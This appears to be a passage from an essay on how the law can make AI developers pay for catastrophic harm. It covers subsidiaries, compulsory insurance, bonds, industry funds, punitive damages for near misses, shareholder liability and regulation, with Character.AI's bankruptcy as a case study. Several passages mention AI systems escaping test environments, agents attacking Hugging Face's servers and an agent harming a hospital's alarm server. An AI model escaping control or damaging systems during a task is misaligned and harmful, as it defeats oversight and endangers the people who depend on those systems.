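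In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, most of the judges thought that if $10,000 of insurance was too little, the legislature should raise the minimum. Judge Kenneth Keating dissented because he thought that the owners had deliberately kept the companies short of money to avoid paying victims, and that a law requiring minimum insurance did not permit this. Walkovszky rewrote his complaint to allege that Carlton was running the business as his own, and in 1968 the courts let the case continue.

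An AI developer could do the same more easily, because it can lend a subsidiary a copy of a model and keep the original, while a taxi owner has to put the cabs themselves on the road. The developer could set up a subsidiary with $20 million to run its riskiest tests, and have it rent computing power and license the model from the parent. The developer's expected loss from the project would then fall from $2 million to $20,000. Splitting assets among A-corps would have a similar effect. Courts could pierce the veil, or hold the parent liable if it directed the tests itself, but a careful parent can make the grounds for either difficult to prove.

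Some evidence suggests that businesses respond to liability this way. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated that efforts to avoid liability had increased the number of small companies in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. They inferred this from how much faster small companies multiplied in hazardous industries, so the figure is uncertain.

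### Character.AI's bankruptcy

The company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported.

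The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures from the chief executive's court declaration, as reported by 404 Media. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing power, but its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. In August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. A company losing money this quickly has less left each month to pay victims, so the amount they recover can depend as much on the date of a judgment as on its size.

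Megan Garcia and the other families who had sued over harm to their children settled before the bankruptcy. A court dismissed Garcia's case in October, according to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026). The settlement amounts are undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money came from Google, the other main defendant, but having a rich second defendant was valuable to the families in any case.

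Other claimants are in a weaker position. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) mentions private lawsuits as well as investigations by US states and foreign regulators. Kentucky alleges that Character.ai collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent and used minors' disclosures to improve its model. Bankruptcy does not generally stop a state from enforcing its laws, but a state that wins money has to wait with the other creditors.

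*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names two successful bidders. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC offered more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, for the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney offered $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims it holds. The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8. Even if Disney pays entirely in cash, the two bids would bring in less than $45 million in cash, which is less than the company owes even before bankruptcy costs.

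In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company said it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. The new owner could then run the same chatbots without owing anything for the harm they had already done, and claimants would have to share the sale money. If $30 million remained after secured lenders and lawyers were paid, and the remaining creditors were owed $60 million in total, a family with a $4 million claim would get $2 million, unless an insurer paid the rest.

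The sale also creates a conflict between past and future victims. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general oppose the sale. Jones says they asked the judge to exclude sensitive data and the models trained on it, and cited cases in which regulators had made companies destroy such models. The deal excludes minors' accounts and data but includes the models. Excluding the models too might protect future users, but it would leave less money for people the company has already harmed.

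Investors had a chance to take money out much earlier. In 2024 Google made a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI, which was once worth over $1 billion. The founders moved to Google, and much of the money reportedly went to buying out shareholders. Garcia sued two months later. The deal was not necessarily improper, but it shows how a company's value can reach its owners before the first victim sues.

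### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make a poor company face the full cost of its risks. If the law required the developer to insure against the whole $50 billion loss, a fair premium would be $50 million plus the insurer's expenses. The developer would cancel the project that earns only $10 million. It would also buy the $10 million safeguard if that reduced the premium by $25 million.

A developer has little reason to buy this insurance voluntarily, because it would pay $50 million to avoid an expected loss of $2 million. The other 96% of the premium would cover harm that would otherwise fall on other people. This is a good reason to make the insurance compulsory.

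The premium encourages care only if the insurer can tell how careful the developer is. Shavell imagines an electric company with $200 million in assets and a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot see how well the company trains its staff, the company may spend less on training, because the insurer will pay for an accident. Without insurance, the company would at least be risking its own $200 million. An AI insurer could check whether a test environment has an internet connection, but would have much more trouble judging whether a new model will try to escape it.

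Insurers may also refuse to cover AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude them. Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Exclusions like these affect operators as well as developers. A hospital that buys an AI agent may find that its ordinary liability policy no longer covers what the agent does.

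Insurers are particularly afraid of many losses at once. If 10,000 businesses each have an independent 1% chance of a fire in a given year, an insurer can expect about 100 fires and set its prices accordingly. If the same businesses all use one AI model with a hidden flaw, there may be no claims for years and then 10,000 in a week. Insurers paid around $50 billion after Hurricane Ian in 2022, so they can handle a loss of that size, but they had long records of earlier storms and had spread the risk among many companies. A law requiring $50 billion of cover for AI could amount to a ban if no insurer sold it. A requirement of $500 million would be more realistic, but would leave 99% of a $50 billion loss uninsured.

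### Capital requirements and bonds

The law could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets before starting a dangerous project. A subsidiary with $20 million has an expected loss of $20,000 from the project, which would rise to $500,000 if it had to hold $500 million. The requirement would make splitting up a business less attractive, but the expected loss would still be only a hundredth of the expected harm.

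Raising the minimum to $50 billion would solve this problem but leave the business to a few very large companies. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars in losses but has expected losses of only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude some companies that could easily pay $100,000 for the risk they create. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2005) makes the same objection to both kinds of requirement.

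A bond is safer for victims than an ordinary capital requirement because an independent holder keeps the money, so the developer cannot spend it on computing power or pay it to shareholders. The developer gets it back if no accident happens within a fixed period. Mining companies in the United States already post bonds to ensure that they restore the land. A mine eventually closes, and an inspector can then check whether the land has recovered. Lawmakers would find it harder to decide when to return the bond for an open-weight model, which may still be causing harm ten years after its release.

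### Industry funds and state backing

The Price-Anderson Act combines insurance with a fund that the nuclear industry pays into only after a serious accident. It works as follows:

1. The operator of each large reactor buys $500 million of private insurance, which pays first.
2. If the harm is greater, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. This raises the total to roughly $16 billion.
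3. The operators owe nothing beyond that. Congress has promised to consider how to compensate the remaining victims, but it has not promised a particular sum.

Ten leading AI developers could each promise $1.5 billion toward an accident caused by any one of them, for a total of $15 billion. They would then have a reason to watch one another, as the men in a frankpledge did. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an organization to inspect one another's plants. AI developers may be less willing to open their laboratories to direct competitors, and cooperation on safety could become an excuse to keep new companies out.

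The cap also subsidizes the industry. If a $50 billion accident costs developers at most $15 billion, victims or taxpayers bear the other $35 billion. If each project has a 0.1% chance of such an accident, the subsidy is worth $35 million per project. A government could charge developers a fee for this protection, but it would have to estimate the accident's small probability, which private insurers already find difficult. No accident under the nuclear scheme has come near its limit, so the last step is untested.

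A fund can also pay without a finding of fault, an approach that Americans for Responsible Innovation calls a "net". Victims of a bankrupt developer would get money quickly. But if every developer pays the same fee whatever its safety record, the fund gives them no reason to be more careful.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes making companies pay for catastrophes before they happen. When an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been much larger, the company would owe punitive damages. Courts award these on top of compensation, usually to punish malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them without proof of either.

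In the example, the developer could not pay $48 billion of the $50 billion loss. Since the loss has a 0.1% chance of happening, the expected unpaid harm is $48 million. Suppose the project also has a 10% chance of a warning accident that causes $10 million of damage, such as an escaped model that disrupts one company. If that accident happened, the court would add punitive damages of $480 million, which is $48 million divided by 10%. The developer could afford that, and before starting the project it would expect to pay about $48 million. It would have a good reason to buy the safeguard, provided the safeguard prevents both kinds of accident.

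This is the only remedy here that uses damages to discourage a catastrophe that no court would survive. But it works only if a smaller accident is likely enough to happen first. If the chance of a small accident were 1% instead of 10%, the punitive damages would have to be $4.8 billion, which the developer does not have. If the catastrophe came without an earlier accident, nobody would pay damages. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and an estimate wrong by a factor of ten would change the award by the same factor.

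American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation would rarely be acceptable, and in this example they are 48 times the compensation. In 2007 it added that juries may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, who would include nearly all the possible victims of a catastrophe. A statute could at least give developers fair warning of the penalty, but courts might still strike it down.

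Somebody also has to sue. The attack on Hugging Face looks like a warning accident, since the same agents might have entered a hospital's servers, but Hugging Face has so far decided not to sue. If a small accident could cost $480 million, a developer would also have a strong reason to settle quietly or hide it.

### Shareholders who pay in proportion

Limited liability prevents victims from collecting the remaining $48 billion from the company's owners. Scherer (2016) explains in *Digital Analogues (Part 2)* that when owners were personally liable for all of a company's debts, they seldom invested unless they had a lot of control. Companies therefore had few owners and found it hard to raise money for large projects.

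The law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed a milder form of personal liability in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). Shareholders would pay for harm the company could not afford to compensate, but only in proportion to their shares, and they would never cover another shareholder's portion. Banks and suppliers could not collect from shareholders this way because, unlike a pedestrian hit by a taxi, they can negotiate with the company beforehand.

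After the $50 billion accident, an investor with 1% of the developer's shares would owe 1% of $48 billion, or $480 million. Before the accident, the investor's expected loss from that liability would be $480,000. For all the shareholders together, it would be $48 million, in addition to the $2 million already at stake in the company. The owners would face the full $50 million expected loss and want the company to buy the $10 million safeguard. If they thought managers were ignoring the danger, the share price would fall.

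Small investors would owe smaller but still unpleasant amounts. If the shares were worth $10 billion in total, someone who had bought $1,000 worth would owe $4,800. An investor who owed $480 million might go bankrupt, leaving victims with another judgment-proof defendant. Collecting from thousands of people in different countries would also be slow and expensive.

Investors might sell as soon as they heard of an accident. Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore hold liable whoever owned the shares when managers first learned that large claims were likely, provided no one had sued yet. It is harder to stop shares from gradually moving to investors whom courts cannot reach. Joseph Grundfest, another law professor, argued in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* (1992) that such investors would pay more for risky companies' shares because they would never have to pay the victims.

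California made shareholders proportionally liable for company debts until 1931, so this kind of liability is compatible with having large companies. The tool view only partly supports it. An investor with 1% of the shares and no influence does not direct the company and so is not to blame for the harm. Such an investor could be asked to pay only because they profit from the risk. Starting with shareholders who control the company would be easier to justify.

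### Rules that apply before an accident

All these remedies try to make a company pay more after an accident or set money aside for one. A regulator can instead require the $10 million safeguard before the project begins. Suppose the fine for leaving it out is $20 million and inspectors catch 60% of violations. The developer then expects to pay $12 million for breaking the rule, which is more than the safeguard costs, so it buys the safeguard. The rule works because it punishes the omission, which is far more common than a catastrophe, and because the developer can afford the fine. It also works for disasters so severe that no court would be left to hear the case, since inspectors enforce it beforehand.

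Shavell points out that regulation is only as good as the regulator's knowledge, which is a serious limit for AI. Regulation also does not make companies pay for the harm that remains. Even with the safeguard, the project has a 0.05% chance of causing $50 billion in harm, an expected $25 million. If the project earned $20 million instead of $10 million, the developer could buy the safeguard, meet every rule and go ahead for a $10 million profit, although the expected harm is greater than that. A regulator therefore needs the power to refuse a project as well as to specify safeguards. California's SB 53 requires plans and reports from large developers, but it does not require them to get permission for a project or show that they could pay for an accident.

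Criminal penalties can deter managers even when the company's money runs out, because a person with no money left to lose can still fear prison. But as the cases in the previous section show, prosecutors need an offense that fits the conduct and a manager who had control.

Liability remains important because most accidents will cost far less than $2 billion, and for those the threat of damages works much as it does for a bakery or a demolition firm. Lawsuits also compensate people, which inspections cannot do, and they can uncover dangers that no regulator thought of. An inspector might never have asked Brightwater what its agent would do to a server that runs alarms, but the patient's lawyers will, and other hospitals will hear the answer if the case goes to trial.
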